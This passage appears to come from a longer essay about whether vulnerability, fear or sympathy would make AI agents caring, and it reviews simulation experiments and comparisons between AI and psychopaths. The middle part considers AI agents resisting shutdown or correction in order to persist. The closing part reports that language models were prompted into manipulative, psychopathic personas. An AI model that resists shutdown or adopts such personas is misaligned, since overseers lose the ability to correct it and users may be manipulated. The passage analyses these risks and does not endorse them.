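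In a more demanding test, both agents could benefit from a helpful partner. They moved around a field, and either could have an accident that left it unable to move until the other brought food. Even then, they learned to help only if the programmers had linked their needs. This counts against the idea that shared vulnerability is enough to produce care. Its defenders could reply that the simulation restarted after a death, whereas Christov-Moore and colleagues have in mind agents that cannot start again. These researchers themselves cite the food-sharing result as evidence that extending the self to include others helps care emerge.

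The link that produced sharing looks much like Byrnes's Sympathy Reward. Yoshida and Man did not test a possessor with no needs of its own, but their formula suggests that it would have shared even more readily, because the partner's need would have been the only one to reduce.

Having needs did help the possessor understand its partner. In another experiment, it could see only an "expression" that depended on the partner's energy. It learned what expressions meant by comparing its own expressions with its own energy, then used this to interpret the partner's. Possessors that shared the partner's need and used the decoded expression kept the pair alive for about 2,800 steps on average, compared with about 1,200 when they had not learned to decode it. This supports the concern that an agent without a feeling may struggle to recognise it in others. But these agents had a single need and identical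 bodies, so their task was far easier than learning what frightens a human.

Vulnerability is also dangerous, because an agent motivated to persist might resist shutdown or correction. Christov-Moore and colleagues acknowledge this, but reply that a powerful agent with no stake in the world may be even more dangerous, and that a vulnerable one may accept correction because it shares people's priorities. They offer no experiment to support this hope. A vulnerable agent would have a reason to disobey instructions that conflicted with its survival. *Artificial Emotion* (2025), a survey of the debate over giving machines emotions, reports a milder form of the same worry, that an AI with negative feelings might attend to them instead of its task.

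Leaving out fear would not remove this danger entirely. An AGI with any long-term goal has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it could not achieve the goal afterwards. Fear for itself would add a second reason, which would apply even when the AGI had nothing left to do.

### Comparing AI with psychopaths

Crable goes further than most in calling AI agents sociopathic "by their very nature", on the grounds that they feel nothing for others and don't fear pain or death. *The human biological advantage over AI* (2025) uses the same comparison to argue that an AI's empathy would be simulated, like that of a psychopath who wins a victim's trust and then exploits it without regret.

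The legal scholar Elina Nerantzi (2025), in *“All AIs are Psychopaths”?*, gives a more careful version. She compares AI agents only with people who have the cold and manipulative traits of psychopathy but are not very impulsive. She argues that both can work out how to get what they want but lack moral emotions such as guilt and compassion. She uses the comparison to ask about legal responsibility. If a court would excuse an AI because it cannot be moved by moral reasons, the court should explain why it punishes a psychopath with the same incapacity.

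Nerantzi insists that the likeness is not literal. AI agents are not human, and there is not enough evidence that they are conscious or can feel anything, whereas a psychopath is a conscious person who could in principle feel guilt but does not because of a disorder. *Antisocial Analagous Behavior, Alignment and Human Impact of Google AI Systems* (2024) applies the criteria for antisocial personality disorder to AI, but warns that such comparisons can mislead people about what the systems can do and obscure how they work.

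The analogy also wrongly treats psychopathy as a single trait. In people, fearlessness and coldness often occur separately, as they do in S.M., so an AI's lack of fear is no evidence that it is callous. A lack of feeling would not make it selfish either, because its goals need not be about itself. Byrnes uses "ruthless sociopath" to describe an AGI that pursues its goals with indifference to human welfare. Such an AGI lacks social drives, and adding fear would not supply them.

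Experiments on chatbots reveal little about what a brain-like AGI would do if its reward function contained sympathy and no fear, because a model that has learned from human writing can imitate a frightened person as well as a fearless one. Crable describes work by Roshni Lulla, a doctoral student at USC, who found that a little prompting made language models adopt psychopathic, manipulative or narcissistic personas, whereas strongly kind prompts made them only neutral. This finding may help people spot a chatbot that is starting to behave badly.
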